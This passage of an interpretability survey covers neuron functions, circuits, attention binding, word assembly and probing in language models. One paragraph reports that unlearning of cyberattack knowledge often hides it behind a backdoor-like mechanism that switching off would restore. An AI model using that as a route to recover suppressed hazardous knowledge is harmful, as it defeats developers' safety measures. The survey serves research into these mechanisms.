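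An OpenAI project that Cammarata started reached a similar result the same year. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, and a simulator predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. About 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable by the project's most lenient measure.

For *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect more than 100 properties in seven language models, limiting each probe to a few neurons or just one. In early layers, detecting many of the properties required a combination of neurons that each responded to other things as well. In middle layers, some properties of the wider context, such as whether the text is in French, seemed to have a dedicated neuron.

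By then researchers had a theoretical explanation, superposition, for why a single neuron can respond to unrelated inputs. Most of them moved to learned dictionaries of directions, which a later section covers.

### Circuits for verb agreement

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, using four sentence patterns. One pattern has a distracting noun between subject and verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars", after which the model should prefer "have" to "has". Each example was paired with a version whose subject was switched between singular and plural.

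They wanted to find the smallest set of neurons that accounts for this preference. They scored each neuron by multiplying the difference in its activation between the twins by an estimate of how much one unit of activation changes the gap between the two verbs' logits. For example, if a neuron's activation is 4 on one twin and −4 on the other, and each unit widens the gap by 0.1, the neuron scores 0.8. They then kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations, and ran the model.

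The main measure, faithfulness, is the share of the preference that survives:

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (full gap − gap with no neurons)

Here "no neurons" means that every neuron is set to its average. If the preference for the right verb is 4 in the full model, 3.8 with only the circuit, and 0.5 with no neurons, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5)/(4 − 0.5) = 0.94. The team also ran the reverse test, setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages, which should destroy the preference.

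Circuits of roughly 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and circuits of about 200 scored nearly perfectly on both tests. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons in total. The circuits were as small as those built from the entries of a learned dictionary.

Earlier work missed this for two reasons. First, its comparisons used the output of the whole MLP, whose coordinates are those of the residual stream and need not mean anything individually. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the MLP instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, they used a better method to estimate each neuron's effect, which treats gates, attention weights and normalisation as fixed at the values they take on the given input.

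A small circuit can still be hard to interpret, since 200 neurons could together produce the right verb even if each responded to a confusing mixture of things. The same paper therefore examined what the neurons in a circuit respond to, using a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. To answer it, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The ranking identified 257 important neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 whose existing automatic descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for "say a capital". When the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Suppressing each of the other groups also changed the top answer, except for the "state" group.

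Changing the strength of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions of this kind, which is strong evidence that the neuron's label is accurate. The evidence is weaker for the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, because nobody chose them for being easy to understand. According to the paper, a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

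### How many jobs does a neuron have?

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have a single main function, though many of these also respond to a few related things. About 7% have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

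Cammarata also argues that he and others misread the older evidence. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, introduced superposition with a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network stored the car feature there, later neurons would have to recover it from their combined activity, and he now says that none do. He blames the messy last layer of InceptionV1 on its architecture. With ordinary improvements to the design and the same size and training data, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and the smaller ones had neurons that covered broader categories rather than stranger mixtures. For example, one neuron would respond to many kinds of car that a larger network distinguished.

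He thinks most of the remaining cases result from growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron might mistake its responses for an arbitrary mixture.

The retrained vision networks are good evidence that training doesn't have to produce neurons like those in InceptionV1's last layer. The 90% figure is harder to assess, partly because it counts poles. A neuron that adds one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative counts as two clean poles, although it would look polysemantic to anyone who ignored the sign. Even if 90% of poles are clean, only 81% of neurons would have one main function at each pole if the two poles were independent. The neurons in the 2023 studies had no gates and no comparable negative pole. The models,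 tools and standards have all changed since then, so the difference between 1.7% and 90% doesn't measure how much cleaner neurons have become.

The count also depends on what belongs to "one job", as Cammarata acknowledges. His example is a neuron for the Titanic that also activates, more weakly, for other voyages and steam engines, which could be counted as one job or three. When he considers only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in small samples do not respond to an arbitrary mixture of things.

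A more serious worry is that people are good at finding connections. Someone who can connect "do it yourself" to "iy" can probably also connect citations to Korean. Watching the neuron grow helps, because it shows that the steps really happened. It would help more to give judges a mix of pairs of jobs without telling them which pairs come from the same neuron and which from different neurons. If they also called most of the mismatched pairs "related", the label would mean little.

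### Leaving out the weak activations

A neuron's strongest activations are usually the easiest to understand, so it matters how much the weak ones contribute to the model's output. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which blocks of neurons (the experts) run on each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero on every pass through the model raised the loss by only 2.9%.

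Removing the faint patterns spread over thousands of neurons gives much better evidence than listing texts that make a neuron fire, because it tests what the model's predictions depend on. If the model stored most of its information in those patterns, removing them should have made its predictions much worse.

Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on what it is compared with. Discussing sparse autoencoders in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) pointed out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, and preferred to measure the damage in terms of training computation. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because text is unpredictable. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058, so the avoidable part goes from 0.3 to 0.358. If that part falls with training computation C as 1/C^0.15, roughly the rate for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the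 damaged model is about as good as one trained with a third of the computation.

These numbers are only illustrative, but a third would compare well with the sparse autoencoders of 2024. Bushnaq estimated that inserting one of them at a single layer usually lost the equivalent of more than 90% of the computation, and sometimes more than 99%.

Average loss can also hide damage to rare skills. Bushnaq speculated that one could destroy 95% of the circuits in a model as large as GPT-4 without changing its output much, because the remaining 5% might handle most of the common predictions. The Goodfire team seems to have found a case of this, since they used double-negative activations, which arise when the gate is closed and might have seemed safe to discard, to restore reasoning in the pruned model.

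inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models. This reply to Goodfire fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and asked how many neurons each model needs per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. It also rose in the three other families without experts, from 31,000 to 187,000 in Qwen3 and from 121,000 to 170,000 in Granite.

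If a large model uses 286,000 neurons on one token, it is hard to explain the prediction by listing them. But the number isn't evidence against Cammarata's claim about neurons' functions, since each neuron could still have a single clear function.

The reply also notes that the Goodfire team's original test left untouched the shared expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which runs on every token. When the shared expert is counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the team's rule instead of 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%, which is still low.

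A router can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends only French text to one expert, a neuron there that responds to any noun will fire only on French nouns. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. So in those models, much of the apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

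### Testing written descriptions

If a neuron has a clear function, someone who knows that function should be able to predict the neuron's behavior. Tigges and colleagues grouped each neuron's firings into modes by which earlier parts of the model drive the neuron and which later parts use its output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways.

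Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they undid 73% as much damage as the best possible repair of this kind would. This test covered only text where the neuron fires strongly. The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

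The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. One neuron in the study responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado would pass the test nearly every time, since tornadoes account for so few of the firings. False alarms are also common when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose a neuron fires in 10 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time both for passages where it fires and for passages where it doesn't. The judge will find about 9 or 10 of the true cases and wrongly flag about 500 other passages.

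The simulation and writing tests are harder to pass. To write a passage that activates the neuron more strongly than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, an agent must understand what drives the neuron, or at least search for it very effectively.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that all such results depend on the text the researchers chose. People want to interpret models largely to anticipate bad behaviour in unusual situations, so descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail where they matter most. The post asks for tests on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, on gibberish, on tokens known to cause glitches, on system prompts, and on attempts to get around a model's safety training. It gives no evidence that the descriptions fail there. But the request is reasonable, because a neuron's description is a generalisation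 from the cases its author has seen, and a second mode that never occurs in ordinary text would be missing from it.

### What a neuron adds, as opposed to what makes it fire

Most of the older evidence for polysemanticity concerns the inputs that activate neurons. Later layers don't receive those inputs directly; a neuron passes them only its output vector, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore asked what neurons contribute to the output.

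One example is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" to the vector. It is active when the text is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged only by what activates it, the neuron seems to respond to unrelated topics, like the cat-and-car neuron, and an automatic description of what activates it doesn't mention the name. The sign of the activation also matters. This neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the opposite of its output vector.

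One study used the Jacobian lens to interpret output vectors. According to Anthropic, the lens finds, for each word, the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. The study found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

This figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron has unrelated triggers and a single output, so it would count as clean in one study and perhaps not in the other. The better standard depends on the purpose. Predicting the model's next words requires knowing a neuron's output, while using a neuron to detect harmful text requires knowing its triggers, since a neuron that also responded to the Gospels would raise false alarms. In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detect harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages,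 but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The same neurons' outputs worked about as well as trained methods when used as steering vectors.

The 1% figure also depends on a lens that translates vectors into words. This lens works well for a neuron that adds "John". But a neuron that helps track the position in a line of text, or that cancels what an earlier layer added, may have an effect that no list of words captures well.

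*Neuron Persona Library* reports a cruder but far larger test of output vectors, covering all 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B. Each neuron's output vector was added to the stream by itself, once in each direction, and the model was prompted with "Who are you?". Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (3.9%) described the model as someone or something other than an AI, including one, produced with a neuron from layer 7, that described it as a smallpox virus.

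The replies suggest that many single output vectors carry recognisable content, but they don't show what the model uses that content for, or that it has a neuron for being a smallpox virus. The added vector was up to 1.25 times as long as a typical residual stream vector, far more than one neuron would normally contribute, and it was added in a context where the neuron might never fire.

Output vectors would be much less useful if their meaning changed from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers, and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of them. Several earlier studies had found that representations seem to change with depth, but the findings are compatible, because the whole vector at a position can change a great deal as layers add to it while the direction for "John" stays the same. A fixed meaning is also useful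 to the model, because layers 6 to 30 may all have to use what layer 5 added.

### How neurons recall facts

In most attempts to make a model forget a fact, researchers have to change many neurons before it gives a wrong answer. This suggests that the fact is spread across all of them, which made facts seem particularly hard to study by reading neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that many neurons take part, but add that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so one can still read how the model arrives at the answer.

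As a made-up example, suppose the model has to name the author of the fourth Gospel. One neuron responds to the Gospels and raises the scores of "John", "Luke" and "Mark" by 2 each. Two others raise only "John", by 1 each. One of them responds to the word "fourth" near "Gospel", and the other responds to an earlier quotation from that Gospel in the passage. "John" then scores 4, and "Luke" and "Mark" score 2. "John" stays ahead if any one of the three neurons is removed, and it loses its lead only if both of the neurons that raise it alone are removed. Each neuron has a function that can be described, although none of them stores the fact alone.

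Models store more facts than they have neurons, which the previous section gave as a reason to believe in superposition. Storing each fact as a combination of neurons could also explain this, because 1,000 neurons can form about 8 trillion sets of five. Facts can share neurons, as people shared units in Hinton's network, and each neuron can still have one general job. The model does need enough weights to make the right neurons fire together, so the number of facts it can store depends more on its number of parameters than on its number of neurons.

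Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects well-trained models that are close to full capacity to pack extra features into the residual stream but not into their neurons. The stream needs compression much more. Packing extra features into both would create too much noise, and using neurons to correct the errors would probably do more harm than good. She also notes that VPD, a Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into simpler parts, finds fewer working parts in the MLPs than there are neurons. If the MLPs performed more computations than they have neurons, one would expect more parts than neurons.

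That last argument depends on VPD finding all the parts, and the toy models showed that training can make neurons share computations when features are rare enough. Still, her view fits the 2026 measurements better than the idea that most neurons are arbitrary mixtures.

Spreading a fact over several neurons affects "unlearning", in which developers train a model to forget hazardous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap studied public versions of a model trained to forget material about cyberattacks, and found that most methods appear to hide the knowledge behind something that works like a backdoor instead of removing it. In the made-up case, a method could remove every contribution to "John", or add one neuron that lowers "John" by 5 whenever the text mentions Gospels. Adding the neuron is a much smaller change, and anyone who switched it off would restore the answer.

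## How attention moves properties between words and keeps them attached to the right thing

Attention heads move information between positions, which neurons can't do. For the model to continue "The dogs behind the fence" correctly, attention heads have to bring the subject's grammatical number to the last position without confusing it with the number of "fence", the noun already there.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

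Each head has four matrices. The query and key matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine which positions it copies from. If xᵢ is the normalised stream at the current position and xⱼ is the one at an earlier position (or the same one), the head calculates the score

sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) / √d

where d is the number of dimensions the head works with. The softmax turns the scores into weights Aᵢⱼ. The value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, determine what the head copies. It adds the following to the stream:

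W_O W_V (Aᵢ₁x₁ + Aᵢ₂x₂ + … + Aᵢᵢxᵢ)

Suppose a made-up model stores these values at two of the words and zeros at the other three:

| Word | This noun's number | The subject's number | Main noun of the subject | Animal | Verb due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| fence | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This example omits normalisation and uses a head that works in a single dimension. The head's query is 4 times the value of "verb due", and its key is the value of "main noun of the subject". When the head attends from "fence", "dogs" scores 4 × 1 = 4 and the other four positions score 0. The weight on "dogs" is e⁴/(e⁴ + 4) = 93.2%, and the others get 1.7% each.

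The value matrix reads only "this noun's number", so the mixture is 0.932 × 2 − 0.017 × 2 = 1.83. The output matrix writes this to "the subject's number". The position of "fence" now holds −2 for its own number and 1.83 for the subject's, and the two don't interfere. The head doesn't copy "animal" from "dogs" because the value matrix doesn't read it. If the head had spread its weight evenly over the five words, the plural and the singular would have cancelled out.

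In a real model, several heads may share this work, and the information may stop at other words on the way. It is also hard to tell what a real head is matching, because each score is a single number. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a method for this. They choose a property, collect keys k that match the query q in that property and keys that don't, and calculate

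ΔC = average of qkᵀ for matching keys − average of qkᵀ for the others

Anything the two groups of keys have in common cancels out. A singular value decomposition of ΔC then gives the directions along which queries and keys match.

They applied the method to heads in Llama 3.1 8B that pick out list items belonging to a requested category, such as fruit. For each of five categories, one direction in the queries and one in the keys was enough. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because all queries for fruit are probably much alike, and when the query is constant, ΔC has only one such pair of directions whatever the keys are. An intervention gave more convincing evidence. When they swapped the five-dimensional part of the keys between, say, a fruit and an animal, attention moved from one to the other, much more than when they swapped a random five-dimensional part. Some attention didn't move,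 so these heads also match on properties that the method missed.

### Assembling words from pieces

"Dogs" is a single token, but Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything close to the whole word. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the model can first combine all four pieces at the last one. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 7B builds a vector for the whole word at that position.

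Researchers took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, while keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. A classifier labelled the vector at each item's last token according to its four nearest neighbours. It did little better than chance in the first few layers, but was right 89% of the time at layer 13. With vectors from the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so distinguishing words from non-words depends on having the complete word.

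To find out which word the vector at a word's last piece represents, the researchers split ordinary one-token words into pieces, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At layer 15, the embedding closest to this vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases. For misspelled words, it was that of the correct spelling about 40% of the time. Words that always take several tokens have no embedding to compare with, so the researchers asked the model to repeat a word and inserted the last piece's vector into the prompt. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For about 23% of these words, no layer's vector produced the full word.

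Attention from the last piece of a split word to the piece before it was strong in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. After that, the MLPs seem to supply the word. When the researchers deleted only the MLP outputs that pointed to the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, the share of split words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random had little or no effect. This test is partly circular, because they deleted the vectors closest to the word's embedding and then measured closeness to that embedding. A second test avoids this problem. With country names split in two, the model named the right capital 88% of the time, compared with 74% after random deletions and 41% after the researchers deleted the outputs that pointed to the country.

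*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) used activation patching to trace the assembly of words from their pieces, in the same model, to layer 1 alone. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, in several hops if necessary, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's embedding. The model can therefore start to assemble a word well before the result resembles an embedding. Across twelve models, the process took 1 to 5 layers in those that encode position by rotating queries and keys, and 5 to 10 in those that use a learned vector for each position. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) reports that the first layer of GPT-2, which uses learned position vectors, attends more to nearby tokens, whatever they are.

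As a model combines several tokens into a word, the individual tokens become harder to read from its vectors. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on 428,000 tokens of text to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position. They then tested the probes on 80,606 multi-token words from Wikipedia and on the subjects of 5,063 factual statements. The probes' accuracy for both the current and preceding tokens dropped sharply in early layers at the last token of a word or name, but didn't drop this way at other tokens.

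A failed linear probe doesn't show that the information is gone, although the researchers call this "erasure". Kaplan and colleagues' model could still write out all the pieces of a word from a vector at a similar depth. A better reading is that the model replaces a code for the separate tokens with one for the word, from which it can work out the spelling. The drop is also an unreliable sign of a word. Feucht and colleagues used it to search 500 Wikipedia articles for units that Llama 2 7B treats as wholes. Of the roughly 1,800 sequences they found, 45% were multi-token words or names, but the search found fewer than 2% of all the multi-token words and names in the articles. With Llama 3 8B, which has a larger token vocabulary, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names.

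### Gathering and fetching facts about a subject

The last token of a name also collects facts about whatever the name refers to. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how GPT-2 (the 48-layer version) and GPT-J complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly.

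To see what information the vector at the name's last token held, the researchers applied the unembedding to it and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2, these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In later layers, close to half of the 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. For the average of the name's token embeddings, the share was 4% in GPT-2 and 12% in GPT-J. Deleting the outputs of different layers showed that the early MLPs supplied most of the added information. The measure is loose, since a word like "music" counts for any pianist, but it shows that a lot of information about the subject accumulates before the model has to use any of it.

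They then blocked attention from the final position to chosen words by setting the attention scores to minus infinity in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the words outside the subject, such as "is owned by", cut the probability of the right answer by 35 to 45%, with the greatest effect in earlier layers. Blocking the subject cut it by up to 60%, mostly in later layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before the subject's attribute does. Attention heads extracted the attribute in about 70% of cases.

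A head's value and output matrices are fixed, so it can't fetch the owner for one question and the founder for another just by changing its query. The relation being asked about can only affect which heads attend to the name and how strongly, or which parts of their output later layers use. The matrices of the fetching heads often contain the link between subject and attribute, so such a head can read "Beats Music" and write "Apple" rather than just copy what it reads.

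Later work found that this account does not apply equally to all models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed that early MLPs play a key role in recalling facts in GPT-type models, but found that Qwen-type models rely more on attention than on MLPs. The neuron studies described earlier also found that, within the MLPs, many neurons with broader functions contribute to a single fact.

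### The binding problem

Adding properties together in one vector can erase which object each property belongs to. Suppose "red", "blue", "cube" and "ball" each have their own axis. The sum for "a red cube and a blue ball" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and so is the sum for "a blue cube and a red ball". Keeping a separate stream for each token helps, because a head can copy "red" to "cube" and "blue" to "ball". But if a text places Alice in France and Bob in Thailand and ends with a question about Bob, a head that attends to any country will match both France and Thailand.

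The model could keep track of which person goes with which country by giving both members of a pair the same tag. Suppose the tag is (1, 0) for Alice and France and (0, 1) for Bob and Thailand. When a question is about Bob, the model gets the tag (0, 1) from his name. The dot product of that tag with France's tag is 0, and with Thailand's tag it is 1.

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that LLaMA 30B does something like this. In one experiment, they replaced the activations at the first country with those at the first country of another text. The model then gave the new country's capital when they asked about the first person, and its answers about the second person didn't change. In another, they altered the position encoding as if the two names had changed places, which made almost no difference. So the model must use something stored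 in the vectors, not just how close the words are to each other.

They then tested whether the tag is a vector that the model adds to the rest:

vector at "Thailand" = f(Thailand) + b(2)

Here f(Thailand) stands for the country and b(2) is a tag for the second pair. If this is right, the difference between the second and first countries' vectors, averaged over many texts, should be b(2) − b(1), because the countries average out. The researchers estimated this difference from 500 examples, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. Accuracy fell from at least 99% to between 0 and 3%, because the model gave each person the other's city. Changing the names' vectors instead had the same effect. Changing both the names and the countries made the tags in each pair match again, and accuracy returned to at least 97%. Adding and subtracting random vectors of the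 same length had almost no effect.

The tags also work in other contexts. With three pairs of people and countries, the model was 88% accurate using the task's own tag differences. Replacing these with differences estimated from texts about coloured shapes gave 71%, and differences from short biographies gave 47%. Guessing would give 33%. The method worked better in larger models, but Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task where the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding. When they moved two tags close together, the model could no longer tell the pairs apart. This didn't matter much with two or three pairs, the only numbers they tested, but it could in a longer list.

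### Position, name and pointer

A tag such as b(2) could mean "second in the list". *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) calls this kind of retrieval a "lookback": the model marks each answer with its place in the list and later finds the answer whose mark matches the question. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that place is only one of three things models use to find the answer.

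Their experiment uses two texts. The first pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second, Joe comes first with ale, Ann is second with pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers patch the vector at the last position from the second text into the first, just before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what that vector contains:

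| Content of the vector | Match in the first text | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position: "second" | Joe and jam | jam |
| Name: "Ann" | Ann and ale | ale |
| Pointer: "the word 'pie'" | Pete and pie | pie |

If the patch has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The model needs the pointer as well as the name because attention can't reach later words. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to find "Tim", but the vector at "Tim" can't contain "tea", which comes later. The position of "tea" can store a pointer to "Tim". When the model processes the question, it retrieves this pointer from "tea" and uses it to find "Tim". In groups of three words, models relied more on the pointer when the answer was the first word and more on the name when it was the last.

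Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether the "pointer" is just the retrieved answer, using a second text whose answer, "cod", didn't occur in the first. Patching at the usual layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. So the vector first holds something that works only if the word is in the text, and later holds the word itself. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) reports a pointer in a model that answers questions about images. Patching the vector at a colon token near the end redirected the pointer in 79% of cases at the best layer. Patching the tokens just before the colon one at a time never changed the answer, because the model had spread the information over several of them. The model could spread "plural" over "behind the" in the same way, and an experiment that patches one word at a time would miss it.

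### What goes wrong in longer lists

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 groups. Position controlled the answer for the first and last groups, but in the middle of a 20-group list it accounted for only about 20% of answers in Gemma 2 2B. Many of the other answers were groups close to the right position. The position signal became steadily less precise as the list grew from 3 groups to 20, while the name and pointer signals stayed precise.

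The blur may arise because there is little room to store order. When Lee and colleagues applied their method to heads that match pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, order took up only two or three dimensions of the keys, while the name took up nine or ten. If 20 places were spread evenly over a half circle and the right place scored 4, its neighbours would be 9.5 degrees away and score 4 × cos 9.5° = 3.95, so each would get 95% as much weight as the right place. With three places, the neighbours would be 90 degrees away, score 0 and get 2% as much. The spacing in real models can't be even, because probes separate the first and last groups from the rest much more easily than they separate the middle groups from each other.

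A sharp signal from the name can correct a blurred one from position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues modelled the score of group i as a sum:

score(i) = a bell curve centred on the position + a bonus if i matches the name + a bonus if i matches the pointer

If the bell curve gives the right group a score of 2 and each neighbour 1.8, and the other groups don't matter, the right group has a probability of only 38%. A name bonus of 3 raises it to 92%. The conflicts between signals in the main experiment are artificial. In ordinary text all the signals agree, and the model answered consistently well when the researchers made position agree with the name or the pointer.

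The full formula matched the model's output probabilities with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. The older theory, in which the model uses only an exact position, scored 0.44, below the 0.50 from assuming all groups are equally likely. That comparison exaggerates the importance of the name and pointer. A bell curve for position alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which word in the group was the answer, so much of the improvement comes from treating position as blurred instead of exact.

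The name signal weakened when the researchers put up to 500 tokens of filler between groups. Position then mattered slightly more overall, although in the first half of the list it was almost useless except for the first group. The name signal also fails if several groups have similar names, which becomes more likely as a list grows. The pointer works only if the question first picks it up from the right group, so errors at that step probably affect the pointer too.

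Which weakness matters more depends on the model's design. Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching experiment on 22 models in *Shifting Mechanisms*. Position was the most common of the three mechanisms in all 13 models that rotate queries and keys the same way in every layer. In the other nine, which are newer hybrids that treat position differently in different layers, the most common mechanism was either the name or the pointer.

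To isolate the cause, they compared models with 665 million parameters that differed only in this part of the design. In the hybrid, half the layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, and the other half attend to the whole text but have no position encoding. A probe for an item's place in a list of 20 was right 83% of the time in the hybrid and 95% in the standard model, while a probe for the object paired with the item was right 99% of the time in both. When they limited half the layers to nearby tokens but kept position encoding in the others, the shift towards names didn't appear.

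The hybrid scored 81 at finding several values for one key in a long text, compared with 35 for the standard model. It was worse at choosing between keys made of four hyphenated words, scoring 88% compared with the standard model's 97% when the keys had no words in common, and 57% compared with 85% when they shared two. We would expect these results if the hybrid relies more on names, but three designs are too few to rule out other effects of removing the position encoding.

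Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, measured how many name-task pairs a model can handle, but did not study the mechanism it uses. They lengthened a list of pairs until accuracy had fallen halfway from its one-pair level to chance. Models in the Pythia family reached that point at 3 to 6 pairs, with no steady improvement between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. Qwen2.5 3B reached 24 pairs, the most the test allowed, but the 7B version reached only 16. The median was 3 for models trained with methods from before 2023 and 16 for newer ones. All of these models are small by current standards. In a finer measurement of models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%.

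## Which properties appear at which layers, and whether the model uses them

Neurons and attention heads add to a token's vector at every layer, so what researchers can read from it changes with depth. For the token "dogs", the vector starts as an embedding that identifies the word, and later layers can add its grammatical role, the kind of thing it names and facts about it. To find out which layers contain a property, researchers usually train a separate probe on each layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the property can be read at that layer, but later layers may not use it.

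### The early findings in BERT

Older language software labelled parts of speech first, then worked out the grammatical structure, and then the meaning. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT follows the same order. BERT was trained to fill in missing words, so, unlike in the models described so far, each position can draw on later words as well as earlier ones.

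For each property, they trained one probe on the embeddings, another on the embeddings and layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label. The gain in score from each extra layer then gives a rough average of the layer at which the probe starts to get an example right:

expected layer = (1 × gain₁ + 2 × gain₂ + … + 24 × gain₂₄) / (gain₁ + gain₂ + … + gain₂₄)

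Suppose a probe scores 80 on the embeddings, 86 when layer 1 is added, 88 when layer 2 is added and 90 when layer 4 is added, and the other layers add nothing. The expected layer is (1 × 6 + 2 × 2 + 4 × 2)/10 = 1.8.

Parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical relations between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). These properties appeared in the same general order and at about the same relative depths in a 12-layer version of BERT.

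Individual results vary widely around the averages. Probes got 89% of the part-of-speech labels right from the embeddings alone, and for many properties they got most examples right within the first seven layers. Tenney and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, such as guessing from simple word statistics. The order in which properties appear may therefore partly reflect how many easy examples each dataset contains. Grammatical properties depended on a few layers, while accuracy on some properties of meaning improved gradually across nearly all of them.

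Individual sentences did not always follow the traditional order, which puts entity types before semantic roles. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled "toronto" as a place. They changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only in layers where they also identified "toronto" as the target of "smoked". Here the semantic role helped to determine the entity type.

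### Parse trees as distances

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether BERT's vectors contain a sentence's whole parse tree, which links each word to the word it depends on grammatically. In "The dogs behind the fence bark", "dogs" links to "bark", "behind" to "dogs", and "fence" to "behind". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them. "Dogs" and "bark" are 1 link apart, while "fence" and "bark" are 3 links apart even though they are next to each other in the sentence.

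Their probe is a matrix B that turns each word's vector h into a new vector Bh. It predicts the tree distance between words i and j as the squared distance between their new vectors:

d(i, j)² = B(hᵢ − hⱼ) · B(hᵢ − hⱼ)

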